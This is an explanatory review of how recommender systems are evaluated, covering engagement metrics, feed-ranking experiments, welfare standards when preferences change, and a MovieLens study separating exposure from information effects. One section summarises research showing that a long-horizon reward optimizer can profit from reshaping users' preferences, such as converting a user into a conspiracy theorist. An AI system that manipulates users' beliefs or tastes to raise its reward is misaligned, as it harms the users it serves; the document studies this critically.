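# Evaluating recommender systems beyond engagement: effects on what users know and want

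## What engagement measures, and which effects it misses

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as films on a streaming service, posts in a social media feed, songs, news articles or products in a shop. Recommenders exist because catalogues contain more than people are willing to browse. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it ranks posts because most people have more waiting than they could browse in one session. On Netflix, about 80% of viewing starts from a recommendation, and total viewing came to 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026).

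Companies mostly judge a recommender by engagement, which covers behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares, comments and watch time, and by retention, which is whether and how often users come back over days, weeks or months. These measures record what people did, but they don't show what users learned from the items, whether it was true, or whether users came to want different things. Academic practice has a similar gap. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, by Said, Pera and Ekstrand, criticises the field for treating behaviour as truth and preferences as stable, and cites a review of research on evaluation in which 32% of the papers relied on a single metric.

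### From candidates to a ranked feed

A typical recommender begins by gathering candidates. On X, formerly Twitter, these are posts by accounts the user follows and posts the system finds elsewhere on the platform. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) reported that X published the code of this feed in January 2026. There are too many candidates to examine closely, so a fast, rough model often trims them first. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* reports that about 500 posts remain after this step, and Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* reports about 1,000 videos.

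Next, a more careful model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each remaining item. The marketing news site PPC Land lists 15 such actions for X. Most are welcome, such as liking, replying to, sharing or lingering on a post, but the list also includes blocking or muting the author and reporting the post. The models are elaborate, but much of their input is simple. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that the best predictors are often how much the user engaged with similar items before and how much other users engaged with this one.

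The system then combines the predictions into one score, as a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

and sorts the items from the highest score to the lowest. Some final adjustments may follow. Facebook, for instance, tries to avoid showing several videos in a row.

A post's rank can depend heavily on the weights the company chooses. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply counts 10 and a block counts −50. If a user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.1% chance of blocking its author, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. For post B, the chances are 4%, 3% and 0.2%, so B scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24. B ranks higher because a reply counts ten times as much as a like, even though the user is less than half as likely to like B and twice as likely to block its author.

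There is no agreed way to choose the weights well. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) records what experts from seven platforms and several universities agreed on after a day-long workshop. Platforms would often like to use the weights that maximize long-term retention, but an experiment can test only a few combinations, and estimates from ordinary usage data carry biases that are hard to remove. Predicted engagement is still the core of real ranking formulas, though they also contain hundreds of other terms, including penalties for spam and, on some platforms, predicted answers to user surveys.

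### Why platforms rank this way

Platforms pursue engagement mainly as a means to retention. When Meta reported its results in October 2026, the measure of use it gave investors was the average number of people who opened its apps each day, 3.64 billion (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Cunningham observes that most listed platforms publish only one non-financial figure each quarter, a count of active users, and that their leaders would give up a substantial amount of engagement to raise it. But retention takes months to measure, while clicks can be measured almost immediately, so teams optimize for engagement and trust that retention will follow. Netflix, for example, trains its system on signals such as plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for whether members keep subscribing.

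That trust is based on randomized experiments, which assign people to different versions of a product by chance, so that any systematic difference between the groups afterwards comes from the version. The control group gets the baseline version.

Several platforms have compared their ranked feeds with roughly chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Cunningham and colleagues collect the public results. In a 2018 Facebook experiment, users on the chronological version spent 3% less time after ten days, and their time was still falling when the test ended. In a three-month experiment in 2020, the chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016 onward, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham estimates that engagement ranking usually brings 1% to 9% more daily active users in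 the long run, and 10% to 99% more time spent.

The evidence on time spent is solid, but the public evidence on retention is thinner. Meta did not release the effect on daily users from either of its experiments, and much of the evidence comes from platform staff describing internal tests. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of predicted engagement, because the ranked feeds used the other terms as well and the chronological feeds usually kept some filters for quality and variety. The experiments tracked only the people whose feeds changed, so they missed any effect on those people's friends or on the people who write the posts.

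In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that did not need the platform's cooperation. They paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised an index of self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD), or about a seventh of the typical spread across people. If the feed had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 1.4% of the time, which is below the customary 5% limit for statistical significance. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 SD. The corresponding probability was 8.1%, so this result was not statistically significant, but that does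 not show that the effect is zero.

Switching to the algorithm also shifted users' opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 SD on a combined index. That effect is nearly as large as the one on engagement, but a dashboard of clicks and watch time would not show it.

Companies also use experiments to measure progress over their own older systems. In a test with 8.5 million subscribers in early 2025, Netflix withheld two months of improvements from a control group. The newer system raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days with at least one play by 0.21%. With so many subscribers, even differences this small are distinguishable from chance. An engineer could reasonably call this a success, but whether the subscribers were better off depends on why they watched more.

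### Three routes from a recommendation to a choice

The simplest way a recommendation changes what users choose is by making them consider an item. Nobody compares seven thousand titles before choosing what to watch, and users can't choose a title that never comes to mind. The exposure effect is the change in choices that comes only from making a user consider an item.

A recommendation can also change a user's beliefs. This informational effect can come from the recommendation itself, as when a "top picks" label suggests that the system has predicted a good match, or from the recommended content once the user opens it. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) based their account of recommendation on exposure and information, and tested it on the film site MovieLens.

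An evaluator has to check two kinds of user belief in different ways. An item belief is a user's expectation of how much they will value an item they haven't tried. A world belief is a belief about matters outside the platform, such as news events or health. Trying an item tends to correct an item belief, since a viewer who expected a good film finds out within the hour if it is dull. But watching more videos may never correct a user's false belief about a vaccine. Cunningham argues that engagement captures a person's immediate reaction, which is a fair test of a joke or a picture but a poor test of a factual claim, because a sensational claim attracts clicks whether or not it is true.

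Lastly, a recommender may change what the user values. Such a change is a preference shift if better information about the options does not explain it. For example, someone has undergone a preference shift if they knew what jazz sounded like and disliked it, but love it after a year of hearing it every evening. This differs from discovering that they had always liked jazz, which is a case of learning, though the two are not always so easy to separate.

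These routes are hard to separate using usage data. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models the choices of two million Netflix users to explain why people who are recommended a title are so much likelier to watch it than an average user who is not. It estimates that 51.3% of the gap exists because those people were likelier to watch anyway, 6.8% is the lift that a recommendation would give with any user, and 41.9% is the extra lift among the people the system selects. This suggests that Netflix targets its recommendations well. But the model represents a recommendation as a single "bonus" that covers both being made to consider a title and learning about its quality. The researchers decline to say precisely what recommendations are worth to users, because different mechanisms would have different implications for welfare.

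Preference shifts are even harder to measure. When a person watches one crime series and then five more, the first may have given them a taste for the genre, or they may have liked it all along. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1980s. Zielnicki and colleagues model tastes as changing with viewing history without separating the two explanations, which is enough to predict what people will watch next.

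### A month of cooking videos

Suppose a user, Ruth, watches twenty minutes of cooking videos in the first week of a month and two hours in the last, while the recommender shows her more and more of them. The log records a sixfold rise in viewing, which could have at least four different explanations.

In one case, Ruth has always enjoyed cooking videos and knows what they are like, but she rarely thought to look for them. Now the recommender puts them at the top of her feed, and she taps on them. Her beliefs and tastes haven't changed. If the recommender stopped showing the videos, her watch time would probably drop back to about twenty minutes.

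In another case, the user had assumed that cooking videos were slow and fussy. Then a recommended video teaches her a fifteen-minute dinner, and she raises her expectations of similar videos. Her item beliefs have improved. She already wanted quick dinners, and if the recommendations stopped, she would search for the videos herself.

The month can also go worse in the same way. In several videos, Ruth hears the false claim that microwaving makes food radioactive. She believes it and watches two hours a week to learn how to cook without a microwave. Her aim is still to keep her family healthy, as it was in the first week. The extra watch time comes from a world belief that has changed for the worse.

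In another version of the example, Ruth knows from the start what the videos contain, and only wants to get dinner on the table with as little effort as possible. By the end of the month she cares about puff pastry and gives up her Saturdays to make it, and no fact she has learned explains the change. If someone had described those Saturdays to her accurately and in full in the first week, she would have turned them down.

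Asking Ruth a general question might not show which month she had. *Unqualified Advice and Product Promotions* reports a survey of young adults that included 18 statements about social media and eating. The statement with the highest agreement was that food seen on social media stimulates the desire to eat. A person could truthfully agree because a picture reminded them that they were hungry or introduced them to a dish, or because their tastes had changed.

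The judgement on the recommender differs from month to month. If exposure caused the viewing, the evaluator needs to know what the videos displaced, since losing an hour of sleep is worse than losing an hour of other clips. If Ruth learned about the videos, she is better off by her own standards as long as what she learned was right. The microwave month harmed her, but it looks like a success in the engagement figures. The pastry month is the hardest to score, because Ruth in the first week would call those Saturdays a waste, while Ruth in the last week might call them the best part of her life. Judging by engagement at the end of the month adopts her later view without first deciding that it is the one that should count. Retention doesn't distinguish the four cases either, since she comes back every day in all of them.

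### The evaluator's tasks

The first task is to pick a welfare standard, the rule for which outcomes count as better for the user. This comes first because a team that starts from its existing data will adopt a standard by default, usually that more use is better. The second is to pick measures relevant to that standard, such as what users expect of items, what they believe about the world, and what they say they value. The third is to test the recommender, preferably in a randomized experiment that runs long enough for beliefs and tastes to change. The fourth is to forecast its effects, because some changes take longer than any practical experiment and some recommenders must be judged before anyone has used them. The last is to decide, often between systems that each do better on a different measure.

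## Choosing a standard of user welfare when preferences can change

Most people would say that users should decide whether a recommender has served them well, but a user may want one thing while scrolling, another when asked the next morning, and something else after a year with the product. An evaluator can judge by what users choose, what they say they want on reflection, what they would want if informed, what they wanted before using the system, or what they endorse afterwards. If the recommender has changed what people want, these standards can disagree, and the evaluator's conclusion can depend on which one they pick.

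### Two recommenders with the same score

Suppose a user values each documentary at 8 and each short clip at 3. Recommender A shows ten clips, and by the end the two values have swapped. Recommender B shows ten documentaries, and the values don't change. The user knew both formats well from the start, so the swap under A is a preference shift rather than learning.

| | Judged by the initial values (documentary 8, clip 3) | Judged by the values after A (documentary 3, clip 8) |
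|---|---|---|
| A: ten clips | 30 | 80 |
| B: ten documentaries | 80 | 30 |

Recommenders A and B both score 80 when each is judged by the preferences the user has after using it. Engagement figures can't distinguish them either if engagement follows those final preferences. A scores 30 and B scores 80 when judged by the user's initial preferences.

Asking the user afterwards wouldn't settle whether A or B is better. After A, they would be glad they watched the clips and think ten documentaries a poor use of the time, while after B they would think the opposite.

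### What users choose

Choices are plentiful and easy to record, and an evaluator who relies on them doesn't have to tell anyone how to live. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) grants that this restraint protects pluralism but argues that it depends on assumptions that become fragile once a system shapes the preferences it observes.

Users' choices can be a misleading guide to what they want even when their preferences stay fixed. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have eaten them while hoping that the host would move the bowl.

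Their model splits the user in two. An impulsive self, "system 1", reacts to the item on the screen. A reflective self, "system 2", weighs the whole session, and the model treats its preferences as the person's real ones. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time.
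- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user stays for as long as each item hooks system 1. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W in lost time. Adding the phases gives:

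expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, system 2 foresees this and the user doesn't open the app at all. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the content more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness p | Session length (items) | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
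| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content varies only in moreishness, meaning how strongly it tempts users to keep consuming, the content with the highest engagement gives the user zero utility. A team tracking session length would see steady improvement until the user abruptly left.

Longer sessions can also reflect higher utility. If p stays at 0 and better content raises q from 0.8 to 0.875, the session lengthens to eight items and utility rises to 8. The eight-item session in the table had a utility of 2, so the platform can't tell from session length alone which of the two outcomes it has produced.

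Enjoyable content is often hard to put down, so moreishness isn't always harmful either. Suppose an item's value v rises with its moreishness p, so that v = 2 + p. Utility then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, and falls after that. Engagement keeps rising until p reaches about 0.9, where sessions average more than 14 items and the user gains nothing from them.

Kleinberg and colleagues also work out when engagement is a safe guide. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement brings users close to the best utility they could get. When the most engaging content is not the best, either it is more moreish or it holds system 2's interest longer while giving less value per item. A long series of instructional videos holds interest longer but gives less value per video if one short video would have been enough.

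All of this can happen without a greedy company. The platform in the model aims to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour, and a volunteer writing a browser plugin to reorder the feed would face the same difficulty. The model is theoretical, though, so it can't show how moreish a real feed is. It also assumes that the reflective self is the one whose preferences count.

### What users want on reflection

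Even if welfare is judged by what users value on reflection, recommending those things can fail. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) explains that users may not choose what they value when more tempting options are available. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

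In their model each item has an enrichment value u, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value v, which is its pull at the moment of choice. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the user gives to enrichment when choosing. The options include something off the platform, such as another app, a book or sleep.

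Take a user with λ = 0.25, and suppose that the alternative to watching is an hour of gambling online.

| Option | Enrichment u | Temptation v | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Short clip | 3 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gambling (off the platform) | 2 | 6 | 5 |

If the recommender offers only the documentary, the user gambles and gets 2. If it offers only the science show, the user watches it and gets 6. Adding the clip to the science show lowers the result to 3, because the user chooses the clip. The extra option makes the user worse off, which can't happen in standard models because the user can ignore it.

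The goal is therefore to maximize the enrichment that people consume, which may differ from the enrichment they are offered. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user picks the outside option instead. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option is currently available. For a student who should be revising for an exam, the best recommendation may be something dull enough that they go back to revising.

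They tested the strategy on 1,000 simulated users choosing among 250 items over 50 rounds. It gave users more enrichment than recommending by clicks, by ratings, by temptation alone or by enrichment alone, even when the system had to estimate the values from past behaviour and ratings. Where the platform's items were better for users than the alternatives, recommending by clicks also beat recommending by enrichment alone, because it kept people away from something worse. The strategy also did best in a simulation built on film ratings from MovieLens. Those ratings came from real people, but the researchers had to simulate the choices and assumed that temptation didn't affect the ratings. The results show that the method works if the model describes people accurately, but they don't test whether it does.

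Anwar and colleagues deny that their design is paternalistic. They argue that every recommender serves one of the user's selves, and that a user offered the choice at the start would always pick the system that serves the reflective one. The second claim holds only if the reflective self makes that choice, which a critic would dispute. Still, the argument shows that ranking by clicks isn't neutral.

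Another weakness of reflection as a standard is that people's answers depend on how they are asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read the probability of survival than when they read the equivalent probability of death. Preferences also varied with whether researchers asked people to choose, rate or price the options. Surveys can supply evidence of reflective preferences, but they don't simply record preferences that were already fixed. Reflection also doesn't settle the case of A and B, because before A the user would say on reflection that documentaries are better, and after A they would say that clips are.

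### What users would want if informed

Ruth, the cook who came to believe that microwaves make food radioactive, chose her videos freely. On reflection, she would have said they helped her protect her family. Her viewing counts as a loss only under a standard that corrects her false belief.

Kanwal and Tran propose a modest rule for AI systems: on average, a user's errors about the facts that shape their preferences must not grow over time. The rule covers factual errors but not moral disagreements. Correcting factual errors can change what people want. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that inaccurate folk theories influenced students' preferences about education, and that these preferences changed when the students learned more accurate information.

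An informed-preference standard works well where a recommender has changed beliefs, but it can't resolve a pure preference shift. The user in the example already knew what clips and documentaries were like, so giving them every remaining fact would leave the values at 8 and 3 before A, and at 3 and 8 after it.

It is also unclear how much information a person needs to count as informed. Someone who has never heard jazz can't learn from a written description what it would be like to love it. But if being informed requires having had the experience, the evaluator is asking someone whose preferences the experience may already have changed.

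### What users wanted before, and what they endorse afterwards

Judging by the initial preferences leads to the conclusion most people would expect about A and B. It also stops a company from taking credit for satisfying tastes it created. But suppose another user starts out valuing clips at 8 and documentaries at 3, and comes to love documentaries after a recommender shows them ten. The recommender scores 30 by the user's initial values and 80 by the final ones. These are the same scores as A's, but many people would consider the change in this user's tastes an education.

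The scores leave out something that matters to the judgement. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make this point generally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Changing only the story in an example, and not the mathematics, can make an influence that seemed objectionable seem welcome.

The argument for judging welfare by what users endorse afterwards is that people often learn that something is worth wanting by doing it. A child who finds practising scales a chore may later be grateful for the practice. Kanwal and Tran therefore suggest limiting how much users would regret the path they took when looking back from the end of the period.

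But a recommender can produce a user's endorsement of a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises a similar problem for governments that judge policies by self-reported happiness, since institutions may also shape the aspirations by which people judge their lives. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as what they do. If so, users who look back on their behaviour are not independent judges of it.

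### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues looked for a general rule for such cases. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward set by a fixed function. In their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the reward function depends on the person's current "cognitive state", and the system's actions can change both that state and the world. The cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs and emotions, so an evaluator who uses the model still has to separate false beliefs from preference shifts.

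In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, and the first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates each showing at −100 in his original state and +100 once converted. Doing nothing scores 0 and lets him return to his original state. No policy for what to show him is best by both sets of preferences.

A recommender that learns to maximize clicks over a long period implicitly adds up the ratings the user holds at each moment. For Bob, three showings give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, more than doing nothing would give, so the best policy by this objective is to convert him.

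The same thing can happen with the clips if the shift raises their value enough. Suppose the first clip, worth 3, changes the user's values. If each later clip is worth 8, ten clips give 3 + 9 × 8 = 75 as the user experiences them, and ten documentaries give 80. The clips' total stays 5 lower however long the series is. If each later clip is worth 9 instead, the clips' total is higher from the seventh item on, starting at 57 against 56. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for people with two possible sets of preferences. If a lasting shift allows a higher average reward than any policy that avoids the shift, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause it.

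Planning over a shorter period prevents some influence of this kind. However, it encourages clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but reduces users' trust later. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored planning over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

They compared eight objectives, which cover most of the standards above.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main flaw |
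|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the user holds at that moment | Favours turning people into users who are easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the user holds at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so manipulation can pay even in a single step |
| Initial reward | Those the user held at the start | Can lock in old preferences, or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have held by then without the system | Gives up on improving how preferences develop, and can still favour harmful influence |
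| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system must leave the development of preferences as it would have been | Forbids helpful influence, and often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Still allows influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the evaluator has declared correct | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still lead the user away from it |
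| ParetoUD | Every set the user could come to hold; by each one, the system must do at least as well as doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Judging welfare by what users choose corresponds roughly to real-time reward, and judging it by what they endorse afterwards corresponds roughly to final reward. A standard based on users' informed or reflective preferences is a kind of privileged reward.

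A system that optimizes initial reward ignores the user's future preferences but can still change them. This flaw is less obvious than the others, and Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into the life of a poet and keeps him there, even though he comes to hate it.

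ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, is the most cautious of the eight. Suppose that without any recommender the user would have watched five documentaries and five clips, worth 55 by either set of values. A fails because it is worth only 30 by the initial values, and B fails because it is worth only 30 by the values that A would have produced. A list of ten items passes only if it contains exactly five of each, which is what the user would have watched anyway.

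Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their small invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product. They assume that the system already knows everyone's preferences and how these will change, so better data would not remove the problem. The disagreement is over which preferences should count.

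### Can preference satisfaction justify a recommender?

Designers often justify recommenders by arguing that the system estimates what users prefer and recommends items that satisfy those preferences, and that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that this justification is defective. They say that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and that it relies on older economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They therefore question whether recommenders hold genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare. Milano (2025), in *Automated recommendations*, similarly objects to how the field interprets its data and to its assumptions about what a recommendation is for.

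If Recommender A had predicted that the user would come to like clips, it would have been right, because it showed them the clips that changed their taste. By the end, the user really did prefer clips and the system satisfied that preference, but it is unclear whether this did the user any good.

A defender's best reply is to drop the idea that welfare consists of satisfying preferences, and say instead that preferences are usually the best evidence of welfare. People know more about their own lives than a company does, and someone who overrules them needs a reason. On this view, the justification holds when the user knows what the options are like, impulse doesn't drive the choice, and the system hasn't shaped the preference it satisfies. Beck himself, in *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026), sets out assumptions under which preferences can still guide welfare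 analysis, even for large interventions that may change them.

This reply succeeds for many ordinary recommendations. Someone who likes thrillers, knows what they are like and has a free evening is probably better off for finding a good one. But the platform still has to show that the conditions hold, which it can't do from usage data alone, and for A the last condition plainly fails. This is close to the position of Khosrowi and Beck, who call for research to base recommenders on a sounder theory of welfare, not for an end to recommending.

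Some designers have begun to state their theory of welfare openly. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) is about recommending places to visit, where the user has to make the journey whether or not they enjoy the visit. Two people who visit the same places may differ greatly in how much they mind the journey, so similar behaviour doesn't imply similar welfare. The proposed system would therefore check each suggestion against explicit welfare criteria before making it.

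### A limit on how far preferences may move

An evaluator could limit how far a recommender may move users' preferences instead of deciding which preferences are right. Kanwal and Tran proposed such a limit in January 2026 as one of five constraints on systems that interact with people over long periods. They consider ParetoUD too cautious and see some influence as natural and unavoidable.

Their formula compares the recommender's policy, π, with a baseline policy, π₀. If θₜ stands for the user's preferences at time t, the gap between the two at that time is:

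Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

Here E[θₜ | π] is the average, or expected, state of the user's preferences at time t under the recommender, E[θₜ | π₀] is the same under the baseline, and d is some measure of distance. The recommender has to satisfy two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

B is a total budget for influence up to time T, and δ is a cap on the gap at any one time.

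Suppose that under the baseline the user's values stay at 8 and 3, and that each of A's ten clips lowers the value of documentaries by half a point and raises the value of clips by half a point. If d adds up the two differences, the gap is 1 after the first clip, 2 after the second and 10 after the last. With a cap of δ = 4 and a budget of 20, A exceeds the cap at the fifth clip and the budget at the sixth, when the running total of the gaps reaches 21. B doesn't change the values, so it uses none of its budget.

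Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap. It allows a sudden jump of 4 points but forbids a drift to 5 points over several years. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to the change in the gap from one step to the next. The budget also depends heavily on the length of the period, because even a small permanent shift adds to the total at every step and will eventually exhaust any budget. Finally, because the formula compares averages, it would show no influence from a recommender that was equally likely to push a user two points in either direction.

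The evaluation then depends on the baseline. For a social media feed, the baseline could be a chronological feed or no feed, and users might develop different preferences under each. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a teaching system might need to be compared with a human tutor. They leave the baseline, the distance measure and both limits for others to choose, and they haven't tested their proposal on data. A related approach measures change from a safe shift, a path of preference change that the evaluator is willing to trust.

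A limit on distance also applies equally in every direction, so learning to love documentaries counts as much toward it as losing interest in them. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

### Which standard to adopt

A reasonable default is to judge a recommender by the preferences that users had before they used it, after correcting for false beliefs. This protects users from a system that changes them to serve its own objective, and it counts Ruth's microwave month as a harm. The evaluator should also score the system by users' later preferences. If the two scores favour the same recommender, the evaluator doesn't yet need to decide which preferences should count. If they don't, the evaluator should report both, because an average would hide that the recommender has changed what people want.

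The default is too strict about changes that people welcome, and part of the remedy is to ask people how they would like their preferences to change. Someone who signs up for a course in classical music hopes that their taste will change, so coming to like the music satisfies a wish they had at the start. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't express such wishes directly, and suggest that adding them may help to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence. Taking these wishes into account would distinguish the two recommenders that each scored 30 and then 80, provided that one user had asked to learn to enjoy documentaries and the other had never asked to lose interest in them.

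People welcome many changes in their preferences that they never thought to ask for, and Ruth's interest in pastry may be one of them. The evaluator can look at how such a change came about. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* lists relevant conditions, including that people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and remain able to revise their aims. Ruth's later enthusiasm deserves weight if she still sees other kinds of video, knows how many Saturdays the pastry takes and could easily give it up, but it deserves less if the feed has shown her little else for a month.

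## Measuring what a recommendation tells users about an item

Users' beliefs about an item are easier to evaluate than changes in their preferences, because an evaluator can compare what users expected of the item with how they rated it afterwards, without having to decide which of their preferences should count. But platforms rarely record users' expectations beforehand, and any recommended item gains viewers just by being on the screen.

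### Separating information from exposure

In 2021, Aridor and colleagues used MovieLens to separate the informational effect of a recommendation from its exposure effect. MovieLens is a free, noncommercial website run by a research group at the University of Minnesota. It predicts how many stars, up to five, each user would give a film, and lists eight "top picks" at the top of the homepage. Users find films on the site, watch them elsewhere, and come back later to rate them.

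For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and went down the list three at a time. Within each trio, chance decided which film went into which of three groups:

- Films in the recommendation group could appear among the top picks and in surveys.
- Films in the exposure-only group could appear in surveys but never among the top picks.
- Films in the control group appeared in neither.

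The films in each trio had nearly the same predicted rating, so the three groups suited the user about equally well. Without this matching, comparing recommended films with other films would mostly have shown that the system picks films people like.

On each day that a user returned, a survey listed ten films by title and poster only. For each film they hadn't seen, the user gave the rating they expected and said how sure they were, on a five-point scale. Then they went to the homepage and its top picks. They could put the survey off until their next visit, but the top picks stayed the same until they completed it. The next survey repeated some of the films, so the researchers could measure a user's beliefs about a film before and after it was recommended. They needed the exposure-only group because asking users about a film also brings it to mind.

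The analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months. In the trios from which the user had seen at least one film in a survey or among the top picks, the results were:

| Group | Share of films watched | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | |
| Exposure-only | 1.4% | +0.2 points |
| Recommendation | 3.2% | +1.8 points |

Users were more than twice as likely to watch a recommended film as one from the exposure-only group. The full gain over the control group was 2.0 points, since the paper's table of results shows a gain of 1.8 points on top of the exposure effect. The paper's introduction instead describes the 1.8 points as the gain over the control group.

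The exposure estimate depends heavily on what counts as watching. MovieLens can't track what users watch, so the researchers relied on what users reported. The figures above count a film only if the user had earlier marked it as unseen or gave a viewing date during the study. When the researchers counted every new rating as a viewing, exposure added 1.1 points and recommendation a further 1.3. Some of those ratings may be for films the user had watched years before and remembered only because of the survey, which would inflate the exposure effect.

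Exposure may also account for some of the 1.8 points. A top pick can stay on the homepage for several visits, with a link to its details, while a survey only briefly shows a title and a poster. The comparison therefore measures how much more effect a recommendation has than a brief reminder, and this difference is probably larger than the effect of information alone.

These estimates come from the 2022 version of the paper. In the latest version, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues still conclude that information has a stronger influence than exposure. They add that recommendations work by changing people's beliefs, particularly among less experienced users.

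### How far a belief should move

The researchers' model of beliefs explains why experience would matter. A user's item belief consists of an expected rating and an SD that describes how unsure they are. The site's prediction is a noisy measurement of the match value, meaning how good the film is for that user, and it has an SD of its own. If both follow a bell curve, the best way to combine them is a weighted average:

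new expectation = old expectation + w × (prediction − old expectation)

w = (user's SD)² / [(user's SD)² + (prediction's SD)²]

Suppose a user expects to give a film 3.0 stars with an SD of 1.0, and the site predicts 4.2, also with an SD of 1.0. Then w, the weight on the site's prediction, is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the user's expected rating moves halfway, to 3.6, and its SD falls to about 0.7. If the user had started with an SD of 0.3, perhaps because they had seen the director's other films, w would be 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08, and their expected rating would rise only to about 3.1.

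A recommendation's value depends on what the user would have done without it. Suppose each user could instead rewatch an old favourite they rate at 3.5 stars. The unsure user switches to the recommended film and gains an expected 0.1 stars, while the confident user watches the favourite either way and gains nothing, even if the prediction was excellent. A recommender that is very accurate about films people already know they like can therefore give them almost no useful information.

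Less experienced users have more to learn, but a recommender also has less data on them. If its prediction for a new user has an SD of 2.0, the unsure user's w drops to 0.2 and the new expectation to 3.24. The MovieLens experiment can't show how these two effects combine for real newcomers, because it included only people who had already rated more than 100 films.

### Whether beliefs moved on MovieLens

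On average, a recommendation had no detectable effect on how sure users were or on how close their expected rating came to the site's prediction. Effects appeared only where users had been unsure. For the films users were least sure about, Aridor and colleagues' estimates imply that a recommendation lowered uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and brought the expected rating about 0.06 stars closer to the prediction, a tenth of the shift for the unsure user in the example.

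The measured changes in belief are too small to account for much of the extra viewing. Users were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film for each additional star they expected, and about 2.3 points less likely to watch a film at the highest level of uncertainty than at the lowest. At those rates, the changes in belief would raise viewing by roughly 0.1 points, compared with the 1.8 points that recommendation added.

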